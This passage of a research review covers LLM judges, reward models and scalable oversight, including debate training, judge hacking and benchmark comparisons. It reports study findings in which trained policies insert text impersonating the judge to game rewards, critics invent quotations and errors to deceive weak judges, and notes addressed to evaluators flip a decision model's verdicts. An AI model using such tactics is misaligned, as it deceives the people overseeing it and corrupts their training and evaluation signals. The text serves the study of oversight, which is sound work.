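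Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching data, in which people assisted by a model had outperformed both the model and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions, but some of the original success could have come from participants simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model. This strategy works less well as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

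### Whether judging is easier than solving

If judging is much easier than solving, a weak judge may be able to judge a stronger model's answers without help. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but classified proposed answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. Some of this difference is real, because a model that approved all its own answers would be right only 60% to 74% of the time.

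But a model can also solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, asked several models to solve questions and, separately, to choose the better of two answers to each. When a model had solved a question correctly, it chose the wrong answer 15% to 35% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models seemed to solve problems less well while judging.

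Sun and colleagues reduced this loss with an ordinary improvement to the judge that needs no opponent. They made a 7-billion-parameter judge solve each problem before comparing the answers, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. The judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67.0% to 72.7%.

It can't help much with problems the judge can't solve, though. Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, and when Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, every model's judging accuracy rose to about 95%. Solving ability therefore seems to be the main limit on judging for these tasks. A judge assessing a stronger model has no correct answer to read, so it needs equivalent help from another source.

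A critic can help a weaker judge by reducing what the judge has to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that in mathematics, people can often check a specific claim of error, such as a counterexample or an invalid step, even when they can't check the full solution. This works best when the critic finds an error, because to approve a correct solution, the judge still has to decide that no error remains.

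Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another about its answers to difficult science questions and accept the answers that the second model did not revise. These answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Training against a weaker judge

None of the experiments described so far trained the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Only the researchers had the correct answers, which they used to measure progress.

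In the ordinary version, the policy wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight verdicts that favoured the solution. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the policy received 0.75 as solver and 0.25 as critic.

Without the critic, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the judge kept distinguishing right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

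| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. Debate's stability probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. But some of that stability may come from slower training, since Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

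They also tried remedies that don't need a learning opponent. Showing the judge two solutions to compare made reward hacking faster. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. In preliminary runs, adding a critic that didn't learn worked no better than using the judge alone. These results support the claim that a weak judge needs a different training method, at least on these mathematics problems.

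Adding an opponent also creates problems. When critiques had no length limit, the critic wrote more and more, and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's familiar bias toward longer text. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at between 50 and 150 words, and they think that, by default, debate training leads the players to hack the judge. According to their summary of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), debate raised the solver's accuracy but also taught the critic to deceive the judge with false objections.

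Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic now made up quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. This extra round hadn't helped the normal judge, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals. Extra rounds may be worth adding only when the judge is very weak.

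Mathematics suits debate because a critic can often point to an error that the judge can confirm. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when a question has no objective answer.

### The judge's ability or the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, and the overseer's chance of success is

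$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_s - E_o)/400}}$$

where $E_o$ is the overseer's rating and $E_s$ is the stronger system's. These ratings depend on general ability, but not in a straight line. A model that is too weak to play at all has a low, flat rating. Above some level of ability the rating rises steadily, and eventually it levels off because extra ability no longer helps.

Suppose the stronger system leads by 400 Elo points in general ability. If its rating in the game is also 400 points higher, the overseer succeeds 9% of the time. If each point of general ability adds only a quarter of a point in the game, the lead is 100 points and the overseer succeeds 36% of the time. In a good protocol, then, extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the system trying to escape oversight.

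Engels and colleagues fitted the model to four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a wargame. They also considered chains in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of about 52% for debate and 9% to 14% for the other games. Elasky and colleagues note that all the rates fall as the overseen system grows stronger. The fitted model shows how a gap could matter, but not how quickly a policy learns to fool its judge, because each game measures success only once.

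*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tests whether the gap between judge and model or the judge's own ability better explains this. It trained two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, using frozen judges that were not shown the correct answers. The main measure is the share of wrong answers that the judge would have rejected before training but accepts afterwards. The judge's ability is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table shows the results for the smaller policy.

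| Judge | AUC before training | Share fooled late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 37% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 83% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 67% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 99% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 85% |

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, better judges were fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner. The wrong answers that fooled judges were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. One was correct until the last line, where it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

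This isn't enough to rule out the gap, which the study calculates as a measure of the judge's AUC minus a measure of the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the two explanations make similar predictions, and the difference between the correlations had an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model family. The study has one author, who had Claude Opus 5.5 run the computations and write the manuscript, and says he checked all the results.

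Weakening the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did, also doesn't settle whether the depth of hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the policy, because it lowers the judge's ability and widens the gap at the same time. The answer affects where developers should put their effort. If the judge's ability determines the depth of hacking, a better judge remains useful as policies improve, and oversight mostly needs ordinary judge research. If the gap determines it, every stronger policy makes the existing judge less safe to use. An experiment could separate the two by training policies of widely different strength, some much stronger than the judge, against the same judge.

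### What a weak judge can measure

A weak judge is also a problem for people who only want to measure a new model. They can correct the judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with human labels for some of the answers. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed.

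The arithmetic is easiest to see when every answer is right or wrong and the judge's verdicts cost nothing. Measuring accuracy to a given precision then takes

$$n_{\text{with judge}} = n\,(1 - \rho^2)$$

human labels, where $n$ is the number needed without the judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time. A judge that approves everything is also 90% accurate, but its verdicts carry no information and save no labels.

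Now suppose another judge with 90% accuracy rejects every wrong answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the evaluation needs 556 labels instead of 1,000. No judge with that accuracy whose verdicts correlate positively with correctness can save more. In general, for a model with accuracy $p$ above one half, the smallest possible share of the labels is $1/(2p)$, which is at least half. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between approving wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, the squared correlation falls to 0.20 and the evaluation needs about 800 labels. Dorner and colleagues also found smaller savings in practice than their limit allows.

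The limit applies to the usual leaderboard setup when an older model grades a better new one, unless help from a critic or a program makes the judge more accurate than the model it grades. Evaluating frontier models this way therefore poses an oversight problem even if nobody trains on the scores, and better statistics alone can't solve it.

A judge's mistakes may also be the same as the model's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. A simplified version of their measure is

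$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match 82% of the time by chance. If they match 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and each model is wrong on 55% of the questions that the other gets wrong. Their full measure also takes account of the models' probabilities and of whether they choose the same wrong answer.

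Goel and colleagues found that LLM judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy, and that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. They also found that a strong model gains more from a weak model's labels when the two know different things. The same concern applies to critics. The solver and critic in Kenton and colleagues' debates shared one set of parameters, so the critic may have overlooked the same errors as the solver. A critic from another model family might catch more errors, but Kenton and colleagues' early runs suggest that it would need to keep learning alongside the solver.

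## How far the research communities and their progress have diverged

AI-based evaluation could still have a separate research community if the people who work on it and those who work on reward models ignore each other. The most direct evidence is a citation count covering evaluation metrics, reward models and LLM judges, which Gehrmann published in October 2025.

### Who cites whom

Fewer than 10% of the citations Gehrmann counted went from one field to another among evaluation metrics, LLM judges and reward models. For each year from 2021 to 2025, he collected up to 300 papers per field from the search engine Semantic Scholar, along with the papers they cite, which gave about 10,000 citations a year for each field. He assigned the cited papers to fields by keywords in their titles and abstracts: "metric" or "metrics" for evaluation metrics, "judge" for LLM judges, and "reward", "reinforcement"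 or "policy" for reward models.

| | Evaluation metrics | Reward models | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations within the field | 15–20% | Almost 40% | Too few papers to say |
| Venues cited most | Spread evenly | Machine learning | Machine learning and language processing |
| Average age of works cited in 2025 | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Citations to work less than two years old | 46.8% | 62.2% | 68.5% |

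The 10% figure is not as low as it sounds, because most papers in these fields mainly cite other things, such as datasets and language models. Even papers on metrics cite other work on metrics only 15–20% of the time. The contrast is sharper for reward models, but the keywords "policy" and "reinforcement" also match papers about robots and video games, so part of the 40% is probably general reinforcement learning. Gehrmann included those words to catch papers from before "reward model" became the usual term, and acknowledges that they may inflate the count. He found similar trends with 100 or 200 papers per field, which suggests that the sample size doesn't explain them.

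A more serious limit is that the search found only 8, 25 and 43 papers on LLM judges in the last three years, compared with 300 a year for each of the other fields. The count therefore mostly measures the distance between reward modelling and an older community that builds metrics for translation and summarisation. It provides little evidence about whether people who study LLM judges read work on reward models, and it has no category for scalable oversight.

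Gehrmann's reading of particular papers supports the count. He notes that the InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier research on training text generators with reinforcement learning and doesn't evaluate its reward model. An influential 2020 paper on learning to summarise from human feedback compared ROUGE with people's preferences, but used neither the newer learned metrics nor the existing collections of human judgements. Since 2024, the number of papers on Google Scholar that mention "evaluation metric" has fallen, while papers on reward models and LLM judges have multiplied. He argues that if these newer fields were building on research into evaluation metrics, mentions of the term should have grown too.

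### Two tests across the divide

Gehrmann ran two small experiments to test whether researchers lose anything by ignoring another field. The first used translation questions from a multilingual version of RewardBench, where an evaluator has to pick the translation that people rated higher. The benchmark's makers had tested only language models and concluded that the harder questions needed more sophisticated methods. Gehrmann gave those questions to CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, and compared it with the two best language models.

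| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

For translations out of English, the older metric, CometKiwi, averaged 77%, against 74% for Aya and 70.5% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann concludes that the sophisticated methods already existed. But CometKiwi was the sole top scorer only for English to Chinese, and for translations into English it averaged 59%, far behind both language models and not much better than guessing. A reward-modelling team that had known about CometKiwi and used it would have had somewhat better results for some languages but much worse results for others.

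The second experiment did the reverse and tested LLM judges on a benchmark for metrics. The benchmark, SEAHORSE, contains more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. Gehrmann gave several language models the same instructions as the human raters and asked them, for 7,793 test examples, whether everything in the summary could be attributed to the original article. The models' answers correlated with the human labels at 0.50 at most, while a metric trained on SEAHORSE reached 0.59. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 also scored below the metric, despite doing more reasoning.

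The trained metric had a large advantage because it had learned from the same kind of labels as those in the test. The judges agreed with the labels in 70% to 74% of cases, about as often as SEAHORSE's raters agreed with one another (73%). Some of the metric's lead may come from learning the habits of these particular raters. Gehrmann allows for this possibility and notes that other researchers have reached opposite conclusions in similar tests.

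Both experiments compared a small model trained for one task with large general-purpose models that were only prompted. Neither included a scalar reward model. The results are good evidence that specialised training can still help, and that benchmark builders should include the best tool from neighbouring fields. They are weaker evidence about reward models, and they don't show that a better metric would have led to a better-trained policy.

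### Have judges overtaken scalar reward models?

RewardBench, the first broad benchmark for reward models, appeared in March 2024. In the results Lambert and colleagues published that June, scalar models scored higher than LLM judges. ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, led with 89.0, while the best LLM judges with open weights, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 8x7B, scored 75.4 and 75.3. Lambert and colleagues left out private companies' models because nobody could reproduce their scores, so the gap between scalar models and the best judges of the time may have been smaller.

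*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be a harder test, and draws partly on unpublished questions from real users. It has 1,865 questions in six subjects. Most offer one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on these. The Ties subject has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, an evaluator should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

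Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions were more closely correlated for their own models than for other developers' models. They suspect that some developers had been tuning their models to do well on the original.

Scores on the new version have risen too. In the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40% on following precise instructions and below 70% on mathematics, while the best scores in its updated table are 66.3% and 89.8%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest average in that table, at 84.1. LMUnit, an LLM judge, is second with 82.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5.

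Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested much newer judges. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on RewardBench 2 and GPT-5.6 scored 87.8%, both with reasoning. It looks as if judges have overtaken the scalar model. But Subramanian used a sample of 300 questions that apparently left out Ties, whereas the official score is an average over all six subjects. Malik and colleagues' table gives enough detail to recalculate the older scores without Ties:

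| Evaluator | Form | Official average | Without Ties, questions weighted equally | Without Ties, subjects weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar model | 84.1 | 89.2 | 84.7 |
| LMUnit 72B | LLM judge | 82.1 | 86.5 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 80.9 | 75.0 |

Depending on the weighting, the small scalar model scores either slightly above Opus 5.5 or about four points below it. With 300 questions, the standard error on the Opus score is nearly two points. So judges have caught up with the scalar models that led in 2024 and 2025, but these results can't show that they are ahead. The improvement in judges is clearer, since Opus 5.5 beats Opus 4 by at least seven points on either weighting. The scalar model is still far cheaper to run.

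The two forms have different strengths, which the averages don't show. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% and Skywork's scalar model 77.6%, presumably because a judge can work through a problem before choosing. On Focus, which tests whether an evaluator notices that an answer strays from the request, Skywork's model scored 98.4% and Gemini 80.5%.

### What reasoning adds

JudgeBench tests whether an evaluator can identify the correct answer in a pair, and judges that reason do better on it. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it, and Opus 5.5 scored 94.7%. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, but with reasoning it took about two minutes per verdict on a laptop. Subramanian's main comparison doesn't include a conventional scalar reward model, so these scores don't show whether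 judges or scalar reward models are better at this task.

It does include 14 *decision models*. A decision model reads a text and a written question about it, as an LLM judge does, but returns a probability for each possible answer in a single pass without writing anything, much like a scalar model. The best of them nearly matched the reasoning judges on RewardBench 2, with 87.0%, but reached only 84.6% on JudgeBench. Given a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 for each question, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. This fits the earlier finding that judges do far better when given the correct answer, and suggests that decision models are limited mostly by their ability to solve the problem, not to compare answers.

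*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced the third common benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Of its 18,593 prompts, 16,038 have a pair of answers and a human preference between them, and the other 2,555 have 32 answers each that a program can mark as right or wrong. Its makers built it because, among the leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores had begun to correlate with worse results from training.

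Subramanian used PPE to test best-of-n selection with 16 responses. On questions with a single right answer, Opus 5.5 chose a correct response 94.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 did so 91.2% of the time with reasoning and 74.4% without. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, reached 90.8% when it checked all 16 responses against the same reference answer, at about a sixteenth of the cost of GPT-5.6 with reasoning. For selection on this scale, writing one good solution and checking every response against it may be a better use of computing power than reasoning about each response separately.

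High accuracy doesn't always come with resistance to manipulation. Two decision models, Mercury-Decide and DReX-Max, had almost the same accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark of tricky instructions, at 88.5% and 88.3%. When Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in each pair, addressed to the evaluator, it reversed 49% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and none of DReX-Max's. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked Mercury-Decide, which a policy could fool more easily.

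### The same tests under different names

Shared benchmarks are evidence that work on judges and work on reward models now overlap. Subramanian calls RewardBench 2 and PPE "judge benchmarks", although both were built for reward models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses JudgeBench to test reward models. *RM-OPD* (2026) tests a generative reward model on eight public "reward-model or LLM-judge suites" without separating the two kinds.

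This overlap was already present in 2024, when Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to test reward models. They took 814 of its 2,985 questions from tests of chatbots or judges, including MT-Bench, and reformatted them. Those 814 include 419 pairs from LLMBar, whose adversarial examples were meant to fool LLM judges. Two years later, Subramanian used the same number of LLMBar pairs to test judges.

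But sharing a benchmark doesn't mean that researchers can compare their scores, because they use different parts of it:

| Work | RewardBench 2 questions | JudgeBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Reward Models* | 1,865 | 620 |
| *RM-OPD* | 633 | 163 |
| Subramanian | 300 | 350 |

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the 102 Ties questions, uses 500 others to develop its evaluator, and tests on the remaining 1,263. *RM-OPD* uses only the mathematics and safety questions, so it omits precise instruction following, on which most models do worst. Scoring also differs. *RM-OPD* turns each four-answer question into three comparisons and requires the evaluator to get all three right, while *Beyond Rubrics* shows a judge all four answers at once. Malik and colleagues try two ways of prompting each generative model and report the better result. Two papers can therefore give quite different scores for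 the same model, and changes in published scores over time partly reflect changes in method.

The vocabulary is merging too. In 2024 Lambert and colleagues proposed reserving the term "generative reward modeling" for judgements used in training. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, instead calls ordinary language models with a judging prompt "general-purpose generative reward models". It also shows these models each pair of answers in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues had done to counter position bias in leaderboard judges.

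Some of the newest work doesn't fit either label. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one method to choose among an agent's attempts at a task, track its progress and supply rewards. The method scores each attempt from 1 to 20, takes the expected score over the model's probabilities, and averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations. On tasks in a computer terminal, a finer scale raised the accuracy of comparisons between attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%. When the method supplied the reward for mathematics training with GRPO, the model reached the same result with about 10% less training.

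The "verifier" of Kwok and colleagues computes an expected score, the same calculation that Liu and colleagues used to turn a judge's scores into rewards and that *TrustJudge* used to make a judge more consistent. Kwok and colleagues still distinguish the verifier from a judge, which they say gives an overall opinion instead of checking details. Gehrmann's complaint about redundant terminology applies here, even though these researchers are now working on much the same problem.

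These examples can't show how common the overlap is, because papers that use both kinds of benchmark are the ones most likely to show it. Repeating Gehrmann's count on papers from 2026 would be a better test, but it would need a broader search for work on LLM judges, since many papers call them evaluators, graders or verifiers. Still, it would be hard to argue from the 2026 work alone that judges and reward models have separate literatures.

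### Who borrowed from whom

Most of the recent methods for training judges were first used on other kinds of models. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning for judges, all of which were already in use for training policies. Developers also added reasoning to judges by applying what had worked for models that solve mathematics problems.

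Rubrics moved the other way, from evaluation into training. Researchers who build metrics have long divided quality into separate criteria, and benchmarks such as HealthBench score answers against written lists of criteria. Developers now use such lists as rewards. Gehrmann notes that rubric-based scoring was important in training models like Gemini 2.5, alongside learned reward models.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines material from research on reward models and LLM judges. Its evaluator is a language model with a written procedure and a library of rubrics, checklists, reference answers, programs that check results, and rules for correcting bias. The library draws on work on reward models, instructions for LLM judges and benchmark documentation. For each question, the evaluator looks up the items it needs, records evidence for each criterion, and then gives a score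 or picks the best answer. The paper reports that this evaluator beats ordinary judges at choosing answers and training policies.

*RightDiff* (2026) treats LLM judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models as alternatives for the same task and compares them on the same tests. It then trains one small model on preferences from each of several sources, including scalar models, GPT-4o's judgements and a rubric-based model. A few years ago, a reward-modelling paper could have left out LLM judges.

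It is harder to show that reward modelling took critiques from scalable oversight. Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise answers in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues followed with CriticGPT in 2024. Many generative reward models now write a critique before their verdict, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists benchmarks that test how well reward models criticise an answer. But the MT-Bench prompt already called for an explanation from judges in 2023, and by then language models did better at many tasks when they reasoned first, so reward-modelling researchers could have arrived at critiques without reading about oversight.

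Researchers in one area sometimes run into a problem that those in another have known about for years. Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer ones. The older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. The judges' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Retraining on the newer models' answers raised it by up to 7.6 points.

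People who train reward models have long dealt with this by collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In Singh and colleagues' case, by contrast, the newer models hadn't learned to exploit the judge, so the loss came only from a change in the kind of answer. The loss might be larger with a policy that had trained against the judge's scores.

### Scalable oversight has moved differently

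Singh and colleagues mention scalable oversight only in passing, to compare their problem with training on tasks easy enough for people to check. The debate experiments described earlier are also hard to compare with RewardBench or JudgeBench because they share no score.

The most these studies share is a type of question, since Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used science fiction stories. Human judges did slightly better in the later study, but the debaters, judges and rules had all changed, so the difference doesn't show progress. Later researchers used code, puzzles and mathematics. Elasky and colleagues measured how well the judge classified proposed answers, while Kenton and colleagues measured how accurate the model became after training.

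A few of these studies report what share of a gap an oversight method closes. That share depends heavily on where the gap begins, which limits its use as a common unit. Kenton and colleagues report about 45%, measuring from the peak accuracy of training with a weak judge alone. Measured from the model's accuracy before training, the same result would be roughly three-quarters.

To build a benchmark for oversight, researchers would need to agree on the questions and answers, the weaker judge, the stronger model and how much training each side receives, and then vary only the protocol. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching offers a template for such experiments, but each team can choose its own tasks and models. A fixed collection of debate transcripts would be easier to share, though it couldn't show what debaters learn to do when they are rewarded for winning.

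Progress in this area is easier to see in the experiments than in the scores. In 2023 the debaters were people or prompted models. By 2026 Kenton and colleagues were training both debaters against a fixed judge and could watch reward hacking develop. That setup is closer to the problem oversight researchers want to solve.

Better language models also help the areas unequally. Subramanian found that, across only 12 decision models, accuracy as a judge had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on a general leaderboard with no judging tasks. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's performance in some subjects, such as mathematics, depended largely on the language model it was built on. A new generation of language models can therefore improve both judges and reward models, even if the researchers developing judges and those developing reward models never read each other's papers. But in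 scalable oversight, it strengthens the system being supervised as well as the supervisor.
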